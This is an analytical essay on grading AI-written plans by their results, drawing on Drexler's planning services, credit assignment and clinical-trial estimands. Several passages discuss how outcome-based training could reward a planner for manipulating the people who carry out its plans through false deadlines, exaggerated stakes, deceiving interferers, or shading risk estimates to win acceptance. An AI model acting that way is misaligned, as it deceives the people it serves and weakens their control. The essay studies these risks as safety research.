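# Separating plan quality from execution and chance when AI-written plans are graded by their results

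## Plans, executors and results

A planning service is an AI system that writes plans for others to carry out and takes no action itself. A shop owner might ask one for a relaunch plan, or an engineering firm for a design. Developers can improve such a system by letting people carry out its plans, measuring the results, and training the system to write more plans like the ones that turned out well. But a plan's result also depends on other things, such as how skilled or careful the people carrying it out were and whether the market rose or collapsed. The result may also take years to measure. Whoever grades the plan has to work out how much of the result was due to the plan itself. Grading mistakes lead to worse plans, because the system is trained on differences that were due to chance or execution. They may also lead to less safe plans, because one way to improve a plan's result is to manipulate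 the people who carry it out.

### AI that proposes, people who choose

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is the fullest statement of the idea of AI planning services. Drexler expects "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform some task, including the task of building new systems. The report argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world. In a summary posted under the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as something that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a book would count, even if it required extensive knowledge of the world.

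Drexler's model case of planning is design engineering. One part of the service talks with the client and turns the conversation into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into a formal specification, going back and forth over objectives and constraints. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. Designs that pass screening are put to use, and that experience informs the next designs. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler expects widely deployed services to learn from their successes, failures and users' reactions. His account therefore already included learning from results, although he gives it only a few lines.

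In Drexler's proposal, people keep the most important decisions. He concedes that the need for speed will push control to machines in missile defence and high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that could make them excellently could just as well suggest excellent options. Clients' preferences can rarely be reduced to a known formula, so the service would offer several plans with different costs, benefits and risks and let the client choose.

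Drexler expects such a service to stick to its job because off-task activity wastes resources, so optimization and selection weed it out. How reassuring this is depends on what the developers score. Any effort a bridge-designing service spends on influencing the builders is wasted if developers score the design on a simulated bridge, but it is no longer clearly off-task if they score what happens after real builders have built it.

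Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, raised a more drastic version of this point in the discussion under Shah's summary. Dai asked why, if someone requested a plan to cure cancer from a plan-making service, the service being bounded would prevent a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might interfere. Dai had in mind plans that go straight to machines, since a person who reads the plan first can reject it if they notice the deception. Shah replied that the deception would then be a feature of the plan and not a goal of the service, and that it would arise only if someone had told the service to maximize outcomes. Shah felt this made the problem easier to address, but admitted being unable to say exactly why.

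That "only if" describes something close to ordinary practice. In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought observed that Drexler's services have clear roles on the large scale "but are individually outcome-based", meaning that developers tune each service on how well its outputs work out. One of their examples is a business advisor, a neural network that developers train on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, using the business returns that follow. They would rather have a supervisor judge in advance whether a decision looks good. Similar training already exists for planners. The method in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, rewards a planner partly for how much its written reasoning helps a second AI model, held fixed, to complete the task.

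### How a plan becomes a result

The executor is the person, team or AI system that carries out a plan. Execution is what the executor actually did, including how closely and how well it followed the plan. A shock is an event outside the control of planner and executor alike that changes the result, such as a flood or the closure of a competitor. The realized outcome, or result for short, is what someone measures after the executor has carried out the plan, fully or partly. Put together:

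**result = f(plan, execution, shocks)**

Here *f* represents how the three inputs combine to produce a result. Their effects need not be additive. For example, a plan that has a shop borrow heavily will leave it more exposed to a bad year than a cautious plan would, though neither plan caused the bad year.

The formula leaves out the plan's effect on its execution. A crew may follow a short plan more closely than a long one, skip a step it finds humiliating, or work late for a target it believes in. A plan therefore affects the result both through its steps and through how it changes the behaviour of the people who carry it out. Most of the difficulties with grading come from this effect on behaviour.

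A field experiment with small businesses suggests how much execution can matter. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave randomly selected Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business assistant built on GPT-4 and detected no average effect on revenues and profits. Yet entrepreneurs who had been doing badly beforehand did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but apparently chose different parts of it to implement. Someone grading the assistant by results would therefore have judged much the same advice harmful in the first group and helpful in the second. Which judgment is fair depends partly on whether plan quality means what happens when people receive a plan or what would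 happen if they followed it.

Training turns these results into rewards. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which a program takes actions, may receive a feedback signal (the reward) after each one, and learns a rule of behaviour (its policy) that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. For a planning service, the action is writing a plan, and the reward is the realized outcome or some corrected version of it. Drexler cautions that a reward is a signal that guides training, and that the trained system need not want it or even represent it. When people say that training gives a system a "reason" to do something, the safe reading is that such outputs have scored well and training has made them more common.

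Credit assignment means working out how much of a result each earlier decision caused. Pignatelli and colleagues stress that feedback in most real problems is noisy, late and carries little information about causes, which makes a lucky success hard to tell from a well-judged one. They collect half a dozen definitions of credit from the literature and find that these agree informally, but that the mathematics remains unsettled. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in training language models on results. An AI agent may take from ten to more than a hundred turns before it receives a single signal of success or failure. When it fails, the simplest methods give a wrong step on the third turn the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. A relaunch plan has the same problem among its own steps, and the decisions the crew makes in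 carrying it out also affect the profit at the end of the year.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a situation close to the planner's. Alice joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays rather badly, but her partner Megan is very strong and scores the winning goal. Because Alice's side won, a basic learning algorithm would make everything she did that day more likely in future. Comparing the win with what she expected beforehand hardly helps. She didn't know how strong Megan was, so she expected an even chance of winning, and the win still looks like her achievement. The paper instead compares the result with what would be expected of a team with so strong a player, which leaves Alice with almost no credit.

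As the paper states, this remedy requires that Megan's strong play not be a consequence of Alice's. That is a reasonable assumption for two children who have just met. It is less reasonable for a plan and the crew that carries it out, because a good plan may be part of the reason the crew performed well. Correcting for crew performance would then remove credit that the plan had earned. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides a result into the part that the agent caused (skill) and the part outside its control (luck). An executor's work involves both, since the planner does not control the crew's talent but does influence how the crew responds to the plan.

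### The shop example

Suppose a planning service writes relaunch plans for shops, and the result is the change in a shop's yearly profit, in thousands of dollars. Plan A is worth 10 when the crew follows it, and plan B is worth 4. A strong crew adds 15 to the result and a weak one subtracts 15. Good demand adds 20 and bad demand subtracts 20. Each condition is equally likely, crew and demand are independent of each other, and neither has anything to do with the plan. (This switches off the arrow from plan to execution for the moment and so makes the grader's job easier than it really is.)

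Each plan then has four equally likely results:

| Crew and demand | Result of plan A | Result of plan B | How many of B's four results this A result beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crew, good year | 45 | 39 | 4 |
| Weak crew, good year | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Strong crew, bad year | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Weak crew, bad year | −25 | −31 | 1 |

Now a grader tries each plan once, in two different shops, and prefers the plan with the higher result. There are 16 equally likely combinations. Plan A has the higher result in 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 of them, or 62.5%. In the other six, plan B has the higher result, sometimes by a wide margin, and the grader picks the worse plan. If A gets a weak crew in a bad year and B gets a strong crew in a good one, A's result is −25 and B's is 39.

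If anything, the 62.5% overstates how informative one run of each plan is. In four of the 16 combinations, both shops have the same crew strength and the same demand, and A always wins by exactly 6. In the other twelve, the two shops' luck differs by at least 10, which is more than the gap between the plans, so the luckier shop always wins. A wins six of these and B wins six, so unless the shops' luck matches, comparing one run of each plan is no better than a coin toss.

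Repeating each plan across many shops helps because the crew and demand terms average out to zero. Over enough shops, the mean result approaches 10 for plan A and 4 for plan B. Mesnard and colleagues say that the simplest training methods likewise give the right answer on average, but with so much scatter that the system needs a great deal of experience to find it.

But averaging works only because luck is unrelated to the plan. Suppose head office sends plan A to every town shop and plan B to every village shop, all of them succeed, and the records show only the plan and the result. Perhaps A would have failed in the villages while B would have succeeded in the towns, or perhaps the reverse. The records are consistent with both possibilities, and adding more shops of the same kind would not change that. Zhang uses a similar toy case, in which a hidden condition determines the action and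 the reward is always the same, to prove that no method can tell from the text, action and reward alone whether the action helped or harmed. This distortion is usually called confounding, and it arises when something influences both the result and either the choice of plan or whether people follow it.

### What a reward for results could favour

If the missing arrow is restored, the wording of a plan can change how a crew works. Replacing plan B's steps with plan A's is worth 6, while getting a weak crew to perform like a strong one is worth 30. If a version of plan B with the same mediocre steps somehow got every shop's crew to perform like a strong one, it would average 19, compared with 10 for plan A. A developer who trained the service on yearly profit would reinforce that version.

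Whether this is bad depends on how the wording does it. A plan might get better work from a weak crew by using simpler language or dropping a step that the crew has no equipment for. This is executor fitting, which means adapting a plan to what its executors can understand and do, and it is much of a good planner's job. A plan might also set a false deadline, exaggerate the consequences of a failed relaunch, or arrange the work so that nobody is free to depart from the instructions. This is executor management, which means raising the result by steering people's effort, beliefs or freedom to deviate rather than by improving the steps. Both kinds of plan can produce the same figure in the accounts.

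Drexler saw part of this danger, arguing in the report that when developers optimize advice for results, they also optimize it to be accepted, and that such a system would at least shade its estimates of costs and risks to win over the client. Drexler proposes optimizing for the result on condition that the client accepts the advice, so that making acceptance more likely gains nothing. This solves the problem at the moment of choice, but not obviously in the year after the owner accepts, when the crew's effort, beliefs and room for judgement still affect the profit.

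The safety question is whether training on results gives a system that only writes plans a reason, in the modest sense above, to steer the people who carry them out. The shop calculation shows that the incentive can be large, but not that training would teach a system to act on it. With one noisy profit figure per shop per year, a service might learn very little about anything, including its crews.

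## Deciding what plan quality means

A grader has to choose whether to score a plan by the average result when people receive it or by the average result if they followed it. The choice matters because the same two plans can rank in opposite orders on the two averages. The grader would still have to make it even with perfect records from a million shops.

Medical statisticians face the same choice because patients stop taking drugs, switch to others or add a second one. For a long time, their standard answer was to compare patients by the treatment they had been randomly assigned, whatever they then took. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, agreed in its guideline E9(R1), *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), that this comparison may not always be the most relevant one. ICH now wants researchers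 to state their *estimand*, a precise description of the effect they want to know, before choosing a method for estimating it. If no reliable estimate is possible, they may have to pick another estimand, but the available data and methods should not dictate the question.

ICH also separates missing data from intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and change what a measurement means. If a patient stops taking a drug, their blood pressure can still be measured, so the data isn't missing. Likewise, a shop that drops a relaunch plan in March still has a profit figure in December, and the grader has to decide whether that figure should count toward the plan's grade.

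### Four quantities

Y(p, e) is the result an executor gets from carrying out plan p in manner e. X(p) is the manner of execution that plan p brings about in that executor. "Manner" covers effort, care and how much of the plan gets done. It cannot mean the literal actions, because an executor cannot perform plan B's actions while carrying out plan A.

| Quantity | What the grader averages | Decision it serves |
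|---|---|---|
| As-assigned quality | Y(p, X(p)) over all executors | Whether to hand this plan to people like these |
| As-followed quality | Y(p, full adherence) over all executors | Whether the steps are sound, and whether it would pay to train people to follow them |
| Quality among would-be followers | Y(p, full adherence) over the executors who would follow p if they got it | Whether someone who will see the plan through should take it |
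| Quality with execution held | Y(p, X(r)) over all executors, where r is a reference plan | Whether to credit the planner with better steps or only with changed behaviour |

All four would be equal if every executor followed every plan exactly and no plan changed how hard or how carefully anyone worked.

As-assigned quality corresponds to what ICH calls the treatment policy strategy, in which researchers use a patient's measurement whether or not the patient stopped treatment. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials Topics requiring clarification*, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) point to an apparent contradiction in ICH's definition, under which stopping is irrelevant to the effect but also part of the treatments being compared. They object that stopping can't be irrelevant, because a treatment may cause it. For plans, too, it makes more sense to treat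 stopping as part of what the grader is measuring. If a plan is so long that crews give up on it, its as-assigned quality should be lower. That quality also depends on the crews and the support they get, so the same plan can have different as-assigned quality in different places.

As-followed quality is one of ICH's hypothetical strategies, which concern what the result would have been if some event had not occurred. ICH is wary of the version in which every patient stays on treatment, because it considers the question ill-defined until someone specifies the conditions under which the patients would have stayed. A crew might finish plan A because head office sent two extra workers, the manager stood over them, or they believed in the plan. Each could lead to a different profit, and the extra workers cost money. A grader who reports as-followed quality therefore has to say what made people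 follow the plan.

The executors who would follow a plan if they got it form what ICH calls a principal stratum. They are not the same group as the executors who did follow the plan they got, and confusing the two can badly mislead a grader. Suppose that only strong crews finish plan A, while every crew finishes plan B. With the numbers from the earlier shop example, shops that finish A average 25 and shops that finish B average 4. The gap is 21, although A's steps are worth only 6 more than B's. A fair comparison looks only at strong crews, who average 25 with plan A and 19 with plan B, but the grader can't see directly which of plan B's shops would have finished plan A. ICH also recommends reporting the size of the stratum, if known, because a plan that works very well for the 5% of owners who would finish it may still be a poor choice for a whole chain.

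None of the strategies ICH names is meant for measuring quality with execution held fixed. The nearest is a hypothetical scenario in which people behave as they would have under a different plan. Holding execution fixed can change which plan is better. The version of plan B imagined earlier, whose wording got every crew to perform like a strong one, has an as-assigned quality of 19, compared with 10 for plan A. If execution is held at the level the plain version of plan B would have produced, its quality falls to 4 and plan A is better. The result depends on which reference plan sets the level of execution. That plan might be current practice or a plain statement of the same steps. Rewards built on this idea come up later, in the discussion of executor management.

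### Bad steps and bad execution

Programme evaluation, the field that studies whether social programmes work, has a simpler and older version of this distinction. *Theory-Based Evaluation* (Rogers, 2007) revisits a 1997 chapter in which the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss credits Edward Suchman with distinguishing two reasons why a programme may not succeed. In an implementation failure, the intended activities never got going, while in a theory failure they did but did not produce the desired effects. A plan with poor as-followed quality suffers from theory failure. If its as-followed quality is high but its as-assigned quality is low, the problem lies in putting the plan into practice.

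Suchman (1969), in *Evaluating Educational Programs*, makes a slightly different distinction. Suchman argues that most programmes try to change some intermediate process that is supposed to cause the result. An obesity clinic, for example, tries to get its patients to lose weight because it expects weight loss to prevent heart disease. Suchman calls it a programme failure if the programme cannot change the intermediate process, and a theory failure if the process changes but the result does not follow.

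The difference matters when someone has to assign blame. Suppose a relaunch plan tells the crew to redo the shop window so that more passers-by come in and profits rise. The crew redoes the window exactly as instructed, but nobody new comes in. This is a theory failure on Weiss's account but a programme failure on Suchman's later one. A grader who took "programme failure" to mean that the crew was at fault would be blaming them for the planner's mistake. Weiss's distinction is better for grading plans because it separates what the crew did from the results.

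Even so, some failures are hard to assign to either the plan or its execution. *Purposeful Program Theory*, a textbook on evaluation, discusses a programme that gives people apples to improve their health, and lists apples that arrived but went uneaten as a possible sign of poor implementation. But a planner who expected people to eat the apples simply because they had arrived also had a poor theory of how people behave. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss spells out the assumptions behind a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people, including that they will hear of it, sign up and attend regularly, that the trainers will teach well, and that employers will hire the graduates. Weiss treats these assumptions as part of the programme's theory, though a grader would call much of what they cover execution. Weiss notes that in practice many trainees drop out or attend erratically.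 A planner who assumed perfect attendance has made much the same kind of mistake as one who misjudged demand.

The final result does not show whether the plan or its execution failed. *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial* (2015) makes this point about health trials with disappointing results, where the two are hard to tell apart unless someone has tracked delivery closely. The SHINE researchers recorded each stage of delivery and corrected problems as they went, which made it more likely that the trial would test the theory. ICH warns that if a trial keeps patients on treatment by means that nobody would use in ordinary practice, its results are a poorer guide to ordinary practice. This is compatible with the SHINE approach because the SHINE researchers wanted something close to as-followed quality, while ICH's warning concerns as-assigned quality. A developer who sends a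 coach to every pilot shop will learn a good deal about the plan's steps but will probably overestimate how much the plan will help shops without coaches.

### The same advice in different hands

The Kenyan experiment shows how much as-assigned quality can depend on who receives the advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, describes 640 entrepreneurs, some of whom received a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp while the rest received a standard business guide. The adviser's average effect on an index of revenue and profit was 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). The interval excludes gains of about half a standard deviation, which other studies had found when AI helped people with tasks such as business writing, but it includes a modest benefit like that of ordinary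 business training.

The evidence is stronger for the drop of nearly 10% among weaker entrepreneurs, and for the gap between the two groups, than for the stronger group's gain of about 15%, whose interval just includes zero. If the same adviser were given to a population with more strong performers, its as-assigned quality would probably rise.

Why the groups differed is less clear, and the explanation changed between versions of the paper. In the early version, Otis and colleagues concluded that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder business problems. If so, a grader would have to consider that they may simply have received worse advice. In the later version, the researchers concluded that both groups got much the same advice but implemented different parts of it. In that case, the advice's as-followed quality may have been similar for both groups, and the difference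 came from how they used it. The later explanation deserves more weight because the researchers revised their own view, but the experiment randomized only access to the adviser, so the explanation is still an interpretation of the data.

A medical experiment shows more directly how much can be lost between advice and result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group's odds of naming one were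 1.76 times as high as theirs.

People ignoring good advice explains only part of this. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of the conversations, so a good share of the loss happened before anyone could follow or ignore the advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added more symptoms later. The models also misread some messages and sometimes gave inconsistent answers to similar ones.

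The rest of the loss came after the models had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Many participants may have been willing to follow the advice but unable to tell which part was right.

The 94.9% is therefore closer to what people would have got if they had described everything and then adopted the whole answer than to the as-followed quality of the advice they received. As-assigned quality includes the effect of the conversation in which the executor explains the situation, so a planning service could improve it by asking better questions, without knowing any more medicine. The three models are old by now, so the percentages are weak evidence of what people would achieve with current systems, but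 a developer could run the same comparison on any planner.

### Advice that people half follow

So far, failing to follow a plan has meant losing some of its benefit. It can also leave people worse off than if they had never received the plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who makes a series of decisions and already has a habit for each situation. An algorithm recommends something else. In each situation the person takes the recommended action with probability θ (the adherence level) and the habitual one otherwise:

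**what the person does = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit**

By design, the model does not specify why people deviate. They might distrust algorithms, or have information the algorithm lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice under this rule is also the best against an opponent who can choose any adherence level of at least θ in each situation. So the rule depends less than it appears to on executors deciding at random whether to follow the advice.

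In their main example, a doctor's habit leads safely to a good state that gives a reward of 1 in every later period. The algorithm recommends reaching the same state through a new treatment, which adds a one-off reward of 0.1. But the doctor isn't used to the new treatment, and the habitual next move from there leads to a bad state with a reward of −1 in every later period. Suppose each period counts half as much as the one before. Then the habit is worth 0.5 in total, and the advice is worth 0.55 if the doctor follows both steps. If the doctor takes the first step but falls back on habit at the second, the later rewards are worth −0.5 instead of 0.5. The new treatment risks a loss of 1 to gain 0.05, so recommending it is worthwhile only if the doctor falls back on habit less than 5% of the time.

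With adherence θ at both steps, the total is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95). At 90% adherence it is 0.455, less than the 0.5 the doctor would get without advice. The total is lowest near 48% adherence, at about 0.27, so a doctor who nearly always ignores or nearly always follows the advice does better than one in between.

If later periods count for more, the permanent loss grows while the bonus stays small. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use this to prove that for any adherence rate below 100%, there are cases in which recommending the best plan does worse than habit by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof does not show how common such cases are. The example depends on a mistake that nobody can undo, and most shops can recover from a bad month. But many real plans have a stage at which stopping is worse than never having started, such as halfway through replacing a roof or a payroll system.

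Single-step plans are different. Suppose the crew either follows the plan or does what it would have done anyway, which is worth h. With adherence θ, a plan worth a yields θa + (1 − θ)h on average, and a plan worth b yields θb + (1 − θ)h. The difference is θ(a − b), so the better plan has the higher average result as long as some crews follow the plans. This assumes that the same share of crews follows each plan, and that those who follow are no different from those who don't. Low adherence shrinks the gap between plans without reducing the luck in each result. If half the crews follow, a gap of 6 becomes 3.

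With several steps the habit term need not cancel, because the two plans may leave the crew in different places when it gives up. Suppose plan A gives 10 if the crew follows it to the end and −8 if the crew abandons it halfway, perhaps because it begins by clearing out the old stock. Plan B gives 4 if the crew finishes and 1 if it doesn't. If a share θ of crews finishes, the averages are:

- plan A: 10θ − 8(1 − θ) = 18θ − 8
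- plan B: 4θ + 1(1 − θ) = 3θ + 1

Plans A and B have the same average result at θ = 0.6, so plan A is the better advice only when more than 60% of crews would finish it. At 80% it averages 6.4 against 3.4 for plan B, but at 50% it averages 1 against 2.5. Plan A's as-followed quality is 10 at every completion rate, so a grader who looked only at that number would recommend it even to a chain in which half the crews give up.

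Sixty per cent can be hard to reach when a plan has many steps. If crews follow each of ten steps with the same independent probability, that probability has to be about 95% for 60% of them to follow all ten. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the World Health Organization puts long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50%.

The share of crews that finish may also differ between the two plans. If fewer than half would finish plan A, plan B is better however few would finish B. If more than two thirds would finish A, A is better even if every crew would finish B. Between those two levels, which plan is better depends on both shares. Ten percentage points of extra adherence add 1.8 to plan A's as-assigned result and only 0.3 to plan B's, so a planner rewarded for as-assigned results has six times as much to gain from keeping crews on plan A, the fragile plan.

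Departing from a plan can also help. In a second version of the doctor's example, the habitual move after the new treatment is better than the recommended one, so a doctor who follows only some of the advice does better than one who follows all or none of it. This can't happen when the plan is the best possible one, but few real plans are. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time. The overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products that were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little history to learn from.

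### Whether ease of execution counts

One view is that a plan people can't carry out is a bad plan, even if its steps would work well for someone more capable. Weiss's list of assumptions supports this, and so does ICH, which observes that a patient's inability to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence that the treatment won't help them much. A developer who graded only as-followed quality would reward plans that only an ideal crew could carry out. Planners can also usually influence whether people follow their plans. At Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues, whom Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite, changed the recommended box sizes for orders where workers seemed likely to overrule the system. Workers then deviated 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%. It seems wrong to deny a planner credit for an improvement like that.

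The opposing view is that as-assigned grades hide bad steps. Imagine a plan C that would cost a shop 20 if the crew followed it, but 95% of crews ignore it and lose nothing. Its as-assigned quality is −1. If 35% of crews finish plan A, A averages −1.7 and ranks below C. The developer could not tell from that comparison how much harm C would do if crews started to trust the service and follow its plans. As-assigned grades can also hide good steps. If half the crews give up on plan A, training will favour plan B, and nobody may notice that A is worth 10 to any chain willing to train its staff.

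Low adherence also makes plans look alike. ICH notes that in trials meant to show that a new treatment is about as good as an old one, the groups may look similar for reasons unrelated to the drugs when patients in both stop their treatments. In the same way, a developer who wants to show that a cheaper planner is as good as the current one could find little difference between them simply because few people followed either planner's plans.

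Counting an abandoned plan as a failure, regardless of profit, penalizes the planner whenever a crew departs from the instructions for good reason, as the merchants did with growing products. A planner that learned from such grades would gain by making deviation harder, which is a form of executor management. ICH allows a similar rule, called a composite strategy, which is often sensible for a medicine: a patient who stops because of side effects counts as a treatment failure.

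On balance, ease of execution should count when the decision is which plan to give to particular people, because they will live with the results of the plan as it is actually carried out. But as-assigned quality, which includes ease of execution, should not be the only figure reported. ICH advises researchers who use the treatment policy strategy to also report how often patients in each group took other medication. A grader of plans can likewise report the share of executors who followed each plan and, where possible, an estimate of as-followed quality. Those figures would expose plan C, and a chain with poor adherence could use them to see what it stands to gain from training.

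Training the planner is harder, because an as-assigned grade rewards both executor fitting and executor management. Weiss makes a related point about teaching in the 1997 chapter. Teaching's good results might come from knowledge, interest, motivation or even anxiety, and an evaluator who wants to know which has to measure these responses separately. Holding execution as it would have been under a reference plan removes the reward for both executor management and executor fitting, so a developer who does this needs another way to reward fitting.

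## Separating the plan from the people who carry it out

Plan quality, in each of these senses, is an average over executors, but a grader has only a list of shops, each of which received one plan and carried it out in its own way. Estimating the average from that list takes some work before the plans go out, because nobody can reconstruct in December how the shops got their plans or what the crews did in March.

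### Recording what people did

The grader needs a copy of the plan as the executor received it, saved before work starts, and a record of what the executor did. Executors revise plans as they work, so a copy collected later may describe what they ended up doing instead of the original plan. Health and education researchers use the term "implementation fidelity" for how closely the work matches the original plan.

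Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, argue that measuring fidelity means measuring adherence. They divide adherence into content (which parts people delivered), frequency, duration and coverage (whether everyone who should have received the programme did). They treat quality of delivery as one of several things that influence adherence, alongside the programme's complexity, the support people get and how keen the participants are. For grading plans it is better to record quality separately, since a crew can do every step of a relaunch plan on time and do it badly. Durlak and DuPre (2008), in *Implementation Matters*, use a longer list that includes quality, changes to the programme and whatever help the comparison group received. A record for one shop might look like this:

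| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | The crew redid the window but skipped the mailing |
| Frequency and duration | It held two of the four promotion weekends, the first a month late |
| Coverage | Three of the five staff had the training |
| Quality | A visiting window dresser scored the window 4 out of 10 |
| Changes and reasons | The crew ran a market stall instead of the mailing, because the address list was out of date |
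| Comparison shops | A shop without the plan copied the window |

Counting completed steps can mislead. If the crew did nine steps out of ten but never ordered the stock, the plan has hardly been tested. Carroll and colleagues would accept departures from a programme as long as people deliver its essential parts, but they say that if nobody knows which parts are essential, people have to deliver all of it. The reason for a departure also matters. If the crew skipped the mailing because the plan assumed an address list the shop didn't have, the plan was at fault.

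The easiest way to get such a record is to ask the crew, but their answers may be unreliable. Durlak and DuPre list two studies that related results to both self-reports and observers' ratings. In one, the self-reports predicted none of three outcomes and the observers' ratings predicted all three. In the other, the self-reports predicted no outcomes and the observers' ratings predicted two. Few studies have made this comparison, but these two suggest sending an observer, at least for spot checks. Whoever scores the execution should do so before seeing the profit figure, because otherwise a good year will make the window look better than it was.

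Execution varies a lot even among people trying to deliver the same programme. Durlak and DuPre found that differences of 20 to 40% between providers in the same study were common. Programmes often got good results with implementation of around 60%. Few studies reached more than 80%, and none reached 100% for every provider.

It is harder to say how much this variation changes results. Durlak and DuPre examined evidence on 542 programmes for children and adolescents, and in 45 of the 59 studies they looked at individually, better implementation went with better results on at least half of the outcomes. They also cite a review of mentoring by DuBois and colleagues, in which programmes that monitored implementation averaged an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for those that did not. In a review by Tobler, well-implemented drug prevention programmes had effects 0.34 larger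 than poorly implemented ones. Derzon and colleagues studied 46 drug prevention programmes with an average effect of 0.02. They projected that the average would have been 0.24 if all the programmes had been delivered consistently and intensively and the comparison groups had received no other help.

Durlak and DuPre conclude that the level of implementation affects outcomes. That is very likely true, but the effect sizes are doubtful because researchers did not randomly choose which schools would deliver a programme well. A school that does so probably has a better head teacher and calmer classrooms, which would help its pupils anyway. The 0.24 is also a statistical projection that nobody has observed.

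A fidelity record, too, reflects both the plan and the people who carry it out. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. Durlak and DuPre report that adaptation was associated with better results in all three studies that measured it, as the car-parts merchants' overrides were for products with growing sales.

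### Why followers make a poor comparison group

Even with a fidelity record, comparing the shops that followed the plan with the shops that didn't can be badly misleading. The Coronary Drug Project, which tested heart drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, is an example. In the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, Curt Furberg describes the results for one of the drugs, clofibrate. About a fifth of the patients died within five years whether they had been given clofibrate or a placebo, so the drug seemed not to work. But among patients assigned to clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer. Someone who saw only these last two figures might conclude that clofibrate saved the lives of people who actually took it.

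The researchers then made the same comparison in the placebo group, where the pills contained no drug:

| Share who died within five years | Took at least 80% of pills | Took fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The gap in deaths between patients who took their pills faithfully and those who didn't was even larger on the placebo than on the drug. Unless the placebo was saving lives, the men who took their pills must have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. They may have looked after themselves better, or the others may have stopped taking pills because they were getting sicker. Adjusting for 40 characteristics of the patients at the start of the trial barely shrank the gap. A later trial of aspirin found the same pattern. Among patients who took their pills faithfully, 6.1% died on aspirin and 5.1% on placebo, compared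 with about 22% of the remaining patients in both groups.

Both explanations also apply to shops. A crew that completes every step of a relaunch plan probably also orders stock on time and answers the phone. And a shop may abandon the plan because it is running out of money, in which case the bad result caused the failure to follow the plan. Either way, shops that followed the plan would have better results than shops that didn't, even if the plan's steps were worthless.

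Furberg concludes that there is no established way to adjust for such differences, and that comparing patients by assigned treatment remains the safest analysis. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, disagree with the first conclusion. They reanalyzed the placebo group using inverse-probability weighting, which takes into account what happened to patients during the trial as well as what they were like at the start. Applied to shops, it would work roughly like this. Suppose only one in four of the shops whose sales were falling in June stayed with the plan. Each shop that stayed counts four times, for itself and for three that quit. The grader repeats this at every check-up, so that the shops still following the plan come to resemble all the shops that started.

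In a 2016 analysis, Murray and Hernán cut the placebo gap from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.0. Their 2018 analysis, which they consider better designed, cut it to almost exactly zero, but with an interval from −12.2 to 13.2. Because that interval includes the original gap, the 2016 analysis is stronger evidence that the adjustment works.

Murray and Hernán's method needs a lot of data. They had 39 measurements of each man at the start and repeated most of them every four months for five years. A developer with one profit figure per shop per year cannot do anything similar. Murray and Hernán could also check their answer, because a placebo should have no effect on deaths. A developer could add a similar check by including a step in the plan that cannot affect profit, such as relabelling the stockroom shelves. The adjustment has failed if crews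 that relabelled the shelves still appear to earn more after it is made.

### Assigning plans at random

The people who get a plan can differ from those who get another plan just as followers differ from non-followers. Suppose that head office thinks plan A is the more powerful plan and sends it mostly to struggling shops. Plan B goes to strong crews 80% of the time, and plan A goes to strong crews 20% of the time. With the numbers from the shop example, the averages are:

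- plan A: 10 + 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 15 = 1
- plan B: 4 + 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 13

Plan A is better by 6 but looks worse by 12. As with the town and village shops, more data never corrects this, because it only brings the averages closer to 1 and 13.

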